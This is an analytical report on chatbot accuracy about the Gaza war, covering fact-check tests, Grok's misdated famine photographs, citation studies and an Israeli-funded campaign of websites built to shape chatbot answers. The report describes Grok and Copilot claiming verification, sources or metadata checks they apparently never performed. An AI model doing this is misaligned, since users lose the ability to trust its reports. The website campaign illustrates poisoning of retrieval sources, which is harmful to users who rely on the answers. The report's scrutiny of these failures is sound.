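Six of the 33 earlier entries concern Israel or Iran, and none concerns deaths in Gaza. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier knocked down by a blast. Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv. Both chatbots also misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT cited an Israeli outlet, a date and a street. These details were all wrong, but they would make the answer look well researched.

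The five errors that survived the fact-checks were:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II mission.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated a video of a September 2025 march in Britain to May 2026.
- Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.
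- Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

The sixth error was new. After the fact-check, Grok withdrew a made-up remark it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor.

For the other 27 claims, Full Fact lists no error after publication. Some of that improvement could be luck, because a chatbot that answers inconsistently will sometimes be right the second time. But luck would also make some right answers wrong. If a chatbot is right half the time, whatever has been published, then out of 100 claims about 25 will go from wrong to right on the second try, and about 25 from right to wrong. Full Fact reports only one new error, so if it repeated every question, luck is a poor explanation. The chatbots also often cited Full Fact's own articles in their corrected answers.

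OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date, but two of the five persistent errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested. Google also said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But it ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read before then.

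These results suggest that the risk is highest in the first hours or days, before anyone has published a reliable account. To measure this for Gaza, testers could ask chatbots about the same strike after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and compare each answer with what the hospitals and the Israeli military had published by then. Full Fact's method would work well for a miscaptioned video, since a fact-checker can find the original, but less well for whether the dead were fighters, which fact-checkers may never settle.

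### False claims and disputed figures

Published fact-checks also help to explain a more favourable result in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions in English based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. The test did not include claims by Israel or Hamas.

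One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected the premise. NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search counted as a failure if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries did not correct most of the false narratives.

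The monastery question is relatively easy for a chatbot with web search. Only one side did the shelling, the answer doesn't change from week to week, and an article refuting the claim will contain many of the same words as the question. Once the search finds that article, the chatbot only has to repeat it.

No such article exists for a disputed death toll from a strike. In an invented example, hospital officials report 20 dead, the military says it hit a command post and killed fighters, and the next day's count is 26. The best answer on the first evening would attribute each account to its source and add that nobody independent had confirmed either one. A chatbot that presents one version as fact may turn out to be right, but it will have claimed more than was known at the time.

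Chatbots have become less likely to decline questions they can't answer. The EBU cites a NewsGuard finding that the share of questions chatbots declined fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation where a simple "we don't know" was needed. Under the EBU toolkit, answers should convey how uncertain a claim is.

The NPR question closest to a disputed figure was how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that DeepSeek and Copilot repeated the claim, and that DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two tests used different languages and different chatbots, so they can't show which difference affected the answers.

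ChatGPT's caution about the petition was justified, but the same caution could mislead users about casualties in Gaza. A chatbot that dismissed every number from a party to the war would also dismiss the Gaza Health Ministry's total. A better answer would attribute the total to the ministry and add what outside checks have found.

NPR's test couldn't detect this fault because every narrative in it was false. A chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. Other tests have found chatbots rejecting true claims. When EBU members asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception, although two astronauts had spent nine months in orbit on a mission planned for eight days. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same kind of mistake about the market fire, and Grok has misidentified real photographs from Gaza. A fair test for a war would mix false reports with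 true ones that sound just as shocking.

### When a state-controlled source counts as a failure

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times. The chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy. The rate was 51 per cent for ChatGPT and 44 per cent for Grok. Claude and Gemini averaged a little over 20 per cent if all four chatbots answered the same number of questions.

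The story names China's Global Times and CGTN and Russia's RT as examples of state-controlled media. It doesn't mention Al Jazeera, which is funded by the government of Qatar and covers Gaza more heavily than most international broadcasters. The result for questions about this war could change a great deal depending on whether Forum AI counts Al Jazeera as state-controlled. A strict definition would also include WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. Under that definition, if a chatbot took the ministry's latest total from WAFA and cited it, the answer would be marked as a sourcing failure despite being correct and properly attributed.

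The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the think tank that criticised the ministry's count of unidentified dead, reported a higher figure. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 per cent of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). Definitions may also explain this difference, since "state-aligned" can cover more outlets than "state-controlled", and the questions were different. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbots presented what they cited as true. ChatGPT's answer about the petition, for example, referred to Chinese state media to cast doubt on them. NPR found that AI answers largely linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did.

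Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from foreign policy experts. That allows it to grade thousands of answers, but errors by the grader can distort the result. Suppose 10 per cent of answers contain a factual error, and the grader catches nine in ten of them but also flags one in ten of the sound answers. It will report

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%,

almost double the true rate. For Gaza, the grader would also need the correct toll for each date. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the data, and the other three companies didn't comment. Human graders are not perfectly consistent either. The BBC found only moderate agreement in a small check of its journalists.

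### Why the error rates can't be ranked

| Test | Questions | Graded by | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 30 common news questions in 14 languages | Journalists | 45% of answers had a significant problem |
| Full Fact | Claims it was about to fact-check | Fact-checkers | 39 major errors, with no total number of answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 false narratives from three states | NPR | About three-quarters debunked |
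| Forum AI | Over 3,100 questions on the news | Its own AI model | State-controlled sources in 35% of foreign-policy answers |

In this table, chatbots failed to debunk about 25 per cent of false narratives and had problems in 45 per cent of news answers. These figures do not show that chatbots handle propaganda better than ordinary news, because the EBU marked answers down for missing links and NPR did not.

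The choice of questions can change a rate just as much. In the EBU study, 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the World Cup had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A test with four questions like the first for every one like the second would give a rate of about 17 per cent. Reversing the mix would give about 40 per cent, with the same assistants and graders. The rate for questions about the previous night's strike in Gaza would probably be closer to 48 per cent than to 9, but nobody has measured it.

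Repeating a test doesn't always show whether the assistants have improved. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in its first study to 37 per cent in its part of the EBU study, but over the same six months the questions changed and the BBC switched from paid versions of some assistants to free ones. If a test reuses exactly the same questions, companies can fix the answers that made them look bad. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

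## Documented chatbot errors on contested incidents

The best-documented chatbot errors of this war are in Grok's answers about photographs of malnourished children in Gaza in July and August 2025. The news agencies had records of who took each picture, where and when, so fact-checkers could check Grok's answers against them. Much less is documented about how chatbots answer questions on the war's larger disputes, such as who caused the explosion at al-Ahli hospital. Nearly all the documented cases come from this war, but few involve a casualty figure.

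### The photograph of Mariam Dawwas

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. According to Al-Qattaa's caption (2025), the mother said her daughter had no known illness and her weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to 10.

The picture spread on X, where users can tag Grok in a thread and get a public reply. When users asked where it came from, Grok said it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, in October 2018. Amal Hussain was a real child whose picture had appeared in news reports about the famine in Yemen. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, AFP, 2025) reports that when users challenged the answer, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the error, but the next day it again told users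 the photograph was from Yemen.

Many people shared the false answer. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing, pro-Palestinian member of the French parliament, had posted the photograph, and users accused him of spreading disinformation. The photograph was genuine and only days old.

A chatbot that admits an error in one thread may repeat it in another, because the admission doesn't change the model. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, gave AFP much the same explanation.

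### Two photographs from the week before

Grok had already made similar errors about two photographs from the Associated Press (AP). The first, taken by Abdel Kareem Hana on 26 July 2025, shows a girl in a crowd pleading for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. A post that correctly placed her in Gaza drew more than five million views. Grok told users she was a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014.

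One user asked Grok whether an AP photograph of a girl in Gaza was from 2014 and whether the account that posted it was propagandist. Grok answered that the picture was from 2014, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks", and that the post aligned with propaganda tactics. Dirga (2025) checked the claim about the date for the Australian news agency AAP in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. Reuters photographers did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, and one picture shows a girl who vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza, but none matches the AP photograph.

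Grok also gave different details in different replies. AAP recorded a reply that dated the picture to 11 August 2014 and credited a named Reuters photographer. DW's *Fact check* (2025) quotes another that dated it to 10 August and said the girl was on a truck. After other users objected, Grok correctly named Hana, AP and Gaza City on 28 July. About 30 hours later, it again said she was a Yazidi girl in Iraq.

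In the second AP case, US Senator Bernie Sanders posted two pictures to rebut Netanyahu's claim that there was no starvation in Gaza. They showed two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful at home in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp, where Jehad Alshrafi photographed him on 23 July. When a user asked what year the images were from, Grok answered that they came from a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. Several users traced the pictures to Gaza, but hundreds of reposts of Grok's answer drowned out their corrections at first (The National, 2025). The claim then spread to Facebook and other sites (Atkinson, 2025).

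On 24 July the French daily Libération put an AFP photograph of a starving child in Gaza on its front page. Grok also dated this picture to Yemen in 2016, and users accused the paper of manipulation.

| Photograph | Where and when it was taken | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, on Libération's front page | Gaza, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
| AP, Yazan Abu Ful | Gaza City, 23 July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
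| AP, girl at a community kitchen | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 | Iraq, 2014 |
| AFP, Mariam Dawwas | Gaza City, 2 August 2025 | Yemen, 2018 |

Users had some reason to check such pictures. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, found that in July pro-Israel accounts disputed genuine images, while pro-Palestinian accounts illustrated the hunger with unrelated ones. Later that summer, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World used a picture of a starving child in a post about Gaza. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the picture was actually taken in Hodeida in 2016.

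### Why chatbots misdate photographs

A reverse image search is the usual way to date a press photograph. The search tool turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for copies that match it. If a copy turns up in an agency's archive, the caption gives the date and place. DW traced the photo of the girl at the community kitchen to AP this way.

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test of chatbots by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The chatbots mostly put the picture into words and then searched the web for those words, which can fit many pictures. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a house in Morocco after an earthquake for one of a shelled house in Ukraine, because both could be described as a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

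"Emaciated girl in her mother's arms" is a description of the same kind. Suppose 100 older pictures fit it, 90 from Yemen and 10 from Gaza. Yemen would be a good guess for a picture drawn from those 100. But Al-Qattaa's photograph was new, so the count is no evidence of where he took it. Nobody outside xAI, Grok's developer, can see how Grok arrived at Yemen, but this explanation fits all four errors, because each time Grok named an older, heavily photographed crisis.

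The Tow Center gave seven chatbot models from mid-2025 ten press photographs each and asked for the place, date and photographer. Of 280 answers, 14 (5 per cent) got all three right. Most users don't need all three, since someone checking whether a picture shows Gaza can ignore the photographer's name. The models did better on places than on dates. GPT-5, the newest model, sometimes seemed to run an actual reverse image search and got everything right in just over a quarter of its answers.

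The models also treated a failed search for a photograph as evidence that it was fake. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had found no copy in the press. Every model in the test labeled at least one genuine photograph as AI-generated.

A detailed answer does not prove that the chatbot checked anything. Microsoft's Copilot said it had searched several image databases, which it listed, and read specific metadata in the file, although the file contained no such data. Grok may also not have done any checking when it cited Reuters and "multiple fact-checks". Adam Berry of the University of Technology Sydney told AAP that Grok may be repeating fact-checkers' phrases without doing the checking.

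### Did Grok's instructions play a part?

Berry also suggested a cause specific to Grok. Companies add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every chatbot conversation. In line 38 of the version of Grok's prompt that it had published, xAI told the chatbot to look for sources representing all parties when a "controversial query" needed a search, and added, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." Berry thought a question about the girl's photograph would probably count as controversial, and said, "I suspect you could be seeing something related to that here."

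*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI added the instruction on 7 July 2025, about three weeks before the photograph errors and so early enough to have affected them. A version from two months earlier had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The software developer Simon Willison posted a copy of the Grok 4 prompt, which contains the same wording (simonw, 2025).

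It is conjecture that the instruction caused the errors, and there are reasons to doubt it. The instruction concerns subjective viewpoints, not matters of fact such as the date of a photograph. Grok also invoked the media in support of its wrong answer, which would be unexpected if the instruction had led it to discount them. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also answered Yemen when AFP showed it the picture of Mariam Dawwas. Le Chat doesn't run on Grok's instructions, and Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

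Grok had shown similar faults before 7 July. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* found that during the June 2025 war, Grok gave contradictory answers about a single AI-generated video, sometimes within a minute.

It is also uncertain which instructions Grok was following when it made the errors. The Decoder dates further changes to 11 and 15 July. Earlier that month Grok had posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed instructions that, as Willison points out, were not in any prompt it had published. The published text is therefore weak evidence of the instructions Grok was following on X.

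Other instructions could have mattered as much. The copy of the Grok 4 prompt also states that Grok's knowledge is "continuously updated", with no strict cutoff, which may make the model less likely to treat a week-old photograph as something it can't know about. The wording of the question could matter too. The user who asked about the girl at the kitchen had suggested the year 2014, and xAI, in its account of the antisemitic posts, said Grok tended to reinforce the leanings of users in the same thread. Like Berry's idea, both of these are untested.

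xAI could settle the matter by showing Grok the same photographs many times with the line and without it. It used experiments of this kind to find the cause of the antisemitic posts. X did not respond when AAP asked for comment.

The four errors do not show a pro-Israel bias, even though all of them moved suffering out of Gaza. Fact-checkers had started from genuine pictures of Gaza, so any wrong location had to be somewhere else. A fair test would include old pictures from Yemen with a Gaza caption, such as the one TRT World used, and count how often Grok accepts the caption. Grok's errors in the June war varied, since it placed the ruined airport in the AI-generated video in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Tehran and Gaza.

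### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

The cause of the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on the evening of 17 October 2023 is still disputed. Palestinian officials blamed an Israeli air strike and reported hundreds dead, and a figure of 500 spread worldwide within hours. Israel denied responsibility and said that a rocket fired from Gaza had fallen short. It later released location data and audio recordings to support this account, according to JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023).

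The day after the Gaza hospital explosion, US President Joe Biden said that the "other team" was probably responsible (Prater and Lichtenberg, *Biden says ‘other team’ is probably behind the Gaza hospital blast*, 2023). Michigan Public's *Fake accounts, old videos and rumors fuel chaos around Gaza hospital explosion* (2023) describes how accounts with false identities spread old videos and rumours.

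The Gaza Health Ministry later put the toll at 471. US intelligence agencies estimated 100 to 300 deaths. In November 2023, Human Rights Watch concluded that a large air-dropped bomb was highly unlikely and that the evidence pointed to a rocket of the kind Palestinian armed groups use, though it called for a fuller investigation. The organization could not confirm the ministry's toll, which it found out of proportion to the visible damage. In 2024, Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, disputed Israel's account of the misfired rocket.

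The first figure of 500 therefore has little support today, but the true toll is unknown. The evidence against a large bomb is strong, and a misfired rocket is the likelier cause, but no investigator has had full access to the site and the remains of the weapon. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a study of coordinated campaigns, still describes responsibility as contested. It classes posts as misleading if they treat deleted messages from Israeli official accounts as conclusive proof of Israeli guilt, since a deletion shows only that someone withdrew a claim.

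Neither the advocates' audits nor the newsroom tests report any chatbot answer about al-Ahli. The nearest record comes from the week before the explosion, when reporters asked chatbots about the new war. The Asia Business Daily's *Did Israel and Palestine Agree on a Ceasefire a Few Days Ago?* reports that Google's Bard said Israel was under a ceasefire and cited a 13 May truce with the armed group Islamic Jihad. Asked again, Bard gave the date as 7 August 2023. When reporters specified 12 October in the question, Bard finally answered that there was no ceasefire.

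The first of those answers was out of date, since the May truce was real but had ended. The second probably gave the wrong year for a real truce, because Israel and Islamic Jihad had agreed to one on 7 August 2022. ChatGPT Plus didn't repeat the error, but it avoided a direct answer and called the truce "fragile", according to Business Insider. Bard and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are no longer available, so these answers are weak evidence about current products.

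The first night's figure of 500 dead at the hospital also appears in later academic work, where a chatbot's search could find it. *Quantifying Extreme Opinions on Reddit Amidst the 2023 Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2024) includes a timeline of the war that states the figure as fact, although the paper was published more than a year after investigators began to doubt it.

### Claims about the attack of 7 October

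The dispute over atrocities on 7 October concerns many separate claims, some true and some false. Nobody seriously doubts that the attackers killed hundreds of civilians in their homes and at a music festival, and took children and old people hostage. Video from the attackers' cameras shows some of the killings.

Within days, reports also spread that the attackers had beheaded 40 babies. Biden said he had seen pictures of beheaded children, and the White House then said he had not. No evidence for the claim emerged, and Israeli records of the dead contradict it. But those records include children, among them an infant in Kibbutz Be'eri, so an answer that no babies died would also be false.

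The evidence on sexual violence is similarly mixed. In March 2024 Pramila Patten, the UN envoy on sexual violence in conflict, reported reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had committed rape and gang rape in several places. Her team also found that at least two widely repeated allegations from Be'eri were unfounded, including one that a pregnant woman had been mutilated. The number of victims is still unknown, and people dispute whether commanders ordered the assaults. Hamas denies that its fighters committed them.

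A chatbot could err by letting its answer on one claim influence its answer on another. If a user gets it to reject the story of the 40 babies and then asks about rape, it may be more likely to deny that too, although the evidence for the two claims is unrelated. It could also cite the evidence of rape to support every story that circulated that week.

The published tests don't show whether chatbots can distinguish confirmed atrocities from invented ones. Early in the war, the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, asked several chatbots whether Hamas was justified in attacking Israel and whether Israel had committed war crimes in Gaza. The first question calls for a moral judgment and the second largely for a legal one, so neither tests that ability.

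After the 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, Grok misidentified a man pictured at the scene as an Israeli hostage whom Hamas had held for more than 700 days. It cited CNN and other credible outlets, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. This happened months after Grok's similar errors with the Gaza photographs.

### The famine finding of August 2025

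Whether Gaza had a famine depends partly on a technical definition. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies and aid groups use to grade hunger, warned in late July 2025 that the "worst-case scenario of famine" was unfolding. The World Health Organization had counted 74 malnutrition-related deaths that year, 63 of them in July. Israel had blocked all food from entering between 2 March and 19 May and had let in limited aid since.

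Israeli officials rejected the warning, though not always for the same reasons. Netanyahu said there was no starvation. A government spokesman, David Mencer, accepted that there was a shortage but said Hamas had engineered it, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. Evidence of hungry children contradicts Netanyahu's claim but doesn't establish who caused the hunger.

On 22 August the IPC reported that famine had begun in the area around Gaza City. Its definition has three parts:

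- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished by weight and height, or at least 15 per cent by the circumference of the upper arm.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Israel's foreign ministry objected that the IPC had lowered the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent and had ignored the death rate. In the first objection, the ministry confused two measures of malnutrition. The 15 per cent threshold applies to arm measurements, and the IPC had used it in other countries before Gaza.

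The objection about deaths is stronger. In an area with a million people, the threshold is 200 deaths a day, while the Gaza Health Ministry had registered fewer than 500 malnutrition deaths during the war by the October 2025 ceasefire. The IPC inferred from the other two indicators, as its rules allow, that the death rate had passed the threshold, but did not measure it. It argued that most malnutrition deaths went unrecorded. That is plausible, since malnutrition is seldom recorded as the cause when a weakened child dies of an infection, but nobody has counted those deaths. In December 2025, after the ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

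Much of the public argument was about individual children, although the famine finding doesn't depend on any one child. Yazan Abu Ful reportedly has a genetic disease, and some commentators took such illnesses as proof that the pictures were misleading. Doctors consulted by the Belgian broadcaster VRT thought a combination of illness and malnutrition was likely. After The New York Times added a note that a child it had pictured had existing health problems, websites in the Balkans announced that the newspaper had admitted manipulating a photograph. SEE Check's *The New York Times Did Not Spread Lies in Reporting on Famine* rejects that reading and cites data from treatment centres, which admitted an average of 112 malnourished children a day from January to May 2025.

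Grok's errors about photographs are relevant to the dispute over hunger because people used those errors to argue that the hunger was exaggerated. But the best-documented errors came before the famine finding of 22 August, so they aren't evidence of how chatbots described it. The EBU had also collected its chatbot answers by then, and the published results of later newsroom tests include no answers about the famine.

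### How often such errors happen

A report on a single case can prove that a chatbot gave a wrong answer, that the error came back after a correction, and that people used the error against a politician or a newspaper. It can't show how often chatbots make such errors, because fact-checkers write about errors that spread and don't report correct answers, such as Grok accurately identifying a photograph.

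On a viral post, even a rare error is likely to appear. If each reply is wrong with probability p, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one wrong reply in n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A chatbot that gets 1 per cent of its replies wrong has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of giving at least one wrong reply in 300. Someone can then post a screenshot of a wrong reply without the rest. The replies in the photograph cases don't show whether Grok was wrong once in a hundred times or nearly every time.

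DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, came closer to an error rate by collecting Grok's replies about one post of the AI-generated video of a ruined airport from the June war. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times. In 31 per cent of its replies before X displayed a community note, a correction that other users write and rate, Grok accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance, and its accuracy improved. Full Fact found the same pattern when it repeated questions before and after its fact-checks. In more than 170 replies about another rumour, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

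Those rates apply to one video and one rumour. *@Grok Is This True?* counts a total of 1,671,841 requests in English for Grok or Perplexity to check a fact on X between February and September 2025. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, 9.5 per cent of which concerned war, and found that most replies reached few people. The answers about Gaza's children therefore spread unusually far, whether or not it was unusual for such answers to be wrong.

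Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled a tenth of the requests to Grok on X in January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". About 5 per cent of the 30,390 answers in their final sample concerned whether an image or video was authentic, which scales up to roughly 15,000 answers over the two months. Only 30.4 per cent of all the answers in the sample named a source or gave a link, so most users had no source to check.

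Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3 per cent of the time. The similar rates offer limited reassurance about Grok's accuracy, because posts on which professionals disagree so often are very different from a press photograph with a date in the agency's archive. A fact-checker with a reverse image search would rarely get the photograph wrong, but Grok did so repeatedly.

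## The sources chatbots cite, and campaigns to change them

Chatbots cite Wikipedia and Al Jazeera especially often when they name sources for their answers about the Gaza war. The best evidence is *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind 2026), which logged real chatbot citations for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the US think tank that found state-aligned media in 57 per cent of answers about conflicts. Israel has also paid contractors to publish web pages for chatbots to find and cite. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the war, but little covers the death toll.

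### Which sources appear in the answers

Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, Siskind's team put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used the ordinary chat products, opened a new chat for each question and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources." Most questions had a neutral version and one slanted towards each side. For example, the neutral question was about the latest casualty figures, and a slanted version was about how many Hamas fighters Israel had killed.

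The chatbots cited Wikipedia most often, 556 times. The website of the US Congress came second, and Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, came third with 228 citations. The chatbots cited Al Jazeera for 70 per cent of the neutral questions about Gaza and 65 per cent of those slanted towards Israel. They cited Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, for 37 per cent of all Gaza questions.

The overall finding that the chatbots cited Al Jazeera "52 percent of the time" must mean that at least one chatbot cited it on 52 per cent of the questions. Three chatbots answering 180 questions would give about 540 answers, and 52 per cent of those would be about 280, more than the 228 citations Siskind counted. If the 70 per cent for Gaza was calculated the same way, and the three chatbots were equally likely to cite Al Jazeera independently of each other, a single answer had about a one in three chance of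 citing it, since 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70.

Siskind says Al Jazeera is prominent mainly because it has more than a million free articles and lets search bots read them. She cites a survey which found that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. Al Jazeera appeared for 70 per cent of the neutral Gaza questions when her team used the chat products, but for 45 per cent when the team sent them through a programming interface.

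Three of the 56 Gaza prompts asked for a number of casualties or of fighters killed. Siskind doesn't report those results separately, and she didn't record how the answers described the Gaza Health Ministry, so her figures don't show how often a chatbot attributes a toll to the ministry, the Israeli military or the UN, or how often it calls the ministry "Hamas-run". The only casualty answer she describes is one about Ukraine, in which Claude cited Pravda, a network of sites that republish Russian state news.

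Her list of state-aligned sources includes the Palestinian news agency WAFA, Chinese embassies and the Kremlin, but no Israeli government source, so the 57 per cent figure can't be used to compare how much chatbots rely on each side's sources.

### How the Western press labels the figures

Chatbots learn from and retrieve newspaper articles, so a label used in the press could reappear in their answers. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) analysed more than 14,000 articles published by The New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English in the first year of the war, looking for two kinds of language that cast doubt on casualty figures. One undermines the source, as in "Hamas-controlled health ministry", and the other questions the number, as in "allegedly".

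The three Western outlets used such language disproportionately for Palestinian tolls. The difference was absent or much smaller in Al Jazeera English. The Western outlets also ran roughly as many stories about Israeli casualties as about Palestinian ones, although there were about 20 times as many Palestinian casualties by the end of that year. Al Jazeera English ran about eight stories on Palestinian casualties for every one on Israeli casualties.

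The study's definition of doubt is open to objection. "Hamas-controlled" is an accurate attribution, even if some readers take it as a warning, while "allegedly" only adds doubt. Hedging one figure more than another can also be reasonable when it is harder to check, and Israel barred foreign reporters from Gaza except on military-controlled visits. But Israel's toll for 7 October needed caution too, since the government lowered it from 1,400 to about 1,200 a month later. Hedging that led readers to think the ministry's total was inflated also misled them, because the independent estimates are higher.

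AlShebli and colleagues did not test chatbots. A chatbot summarising a BBC article might copy its label for the ministry, while one summarising Al Jazeera might have no label to copy. If so, the wording would depend partly on which newspapers block AI systems, and two users could get the same toll expressed with different degrees of doubt.

### Asking a chatbot where it gets its news

In September 2025 the conservative news site Washington Free Beacon claimed that Al Jazeera was one of the two top sources for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on the conflict. Its article, *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source*, based this on the chatbots' own answers about their sources. ChatGPT gave a "rough breakdown" of the outlets it had used most in the past month, listing Al Jazeera and Reuters as "very frequent", the Associated Press and Haaretz as "frequent", and The New York Times and The Times of Israel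 as "occasional".

ChatGPT could not have known this, because a language model has no record of the answers it gives to other users, so it had no statistics for the past month. It can still write a plausible list because its training text contains a great deal about which outlets cover the Middle East. The reasons it gave for preferring Al Jazeera, which included recommendations from university libraries, are no better as evidence. They explain why someone might cite the broadcaster, but they don't explain why the search tool returned its pages.

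Siskind's team gave Claude the list of outlets from their study and asked which were state-aligned. Claude missed WAFA and Iran's Press TV, and named the Cuban agency Prensa Latina, which wasn't on the list.

The article also does not distinguish between the outlets a chatbot calls reliable and the outlets it cites. Gemini's list of reliable sources included +972 Magazine and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, but a chatbot may seldom cite an outlet it calls reliable. The logged citations, which come from a different test, do support the claim that Al Jazeera is prominent. The chatbots' descriptions of themselves add little to that evidence.

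To find out where the tolls come from, researchers would have to ask the same casualty questions many times in the chat products and save each answer with its date, product version, the user's location and every link. They would then have to check that the linked pages contain the number and trace it to whoever issued it. For example, answers that cite Al Jazeera, Reuters and OCHA have only one source for the toll if all three pages repeat the Gaza Health Ministry's figure. The researchers would also record whether each answer names the ministry and what label it uses. None of this is technically difficult, and Siskind has published her citation data, so anyone could start with her three casualty prompts.

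### Clock Tower X

Outsiders know about Israel's campaigns largely because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This US law requires people who do political or public-relations work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts and published material.

Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The firm registered on 18 September 2025 for work worth $6 million through the end of the year, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The money came through Havas, a French advertising group. A later registration form from Clock Tower X (2026) names Havas Media Network as the client, while the U.S. Department of Justice's index of filings lists "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

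The contract called for websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", but much of the work was meant for people. Responsible Statecraft reported that at least 80 per cent of the content had to suit young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a goal of 50 million impressions a month.

The firm set up at least 11 websites with names such as Allyvia, Paxpoint and Fact Signal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Most of them get only a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to a Drop Site News analysis republished as the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). One article on the sites claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl who died in 2024. Both articles concern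 who the dead were or who killed them, which is harder for a chatbot to check than the death toll.

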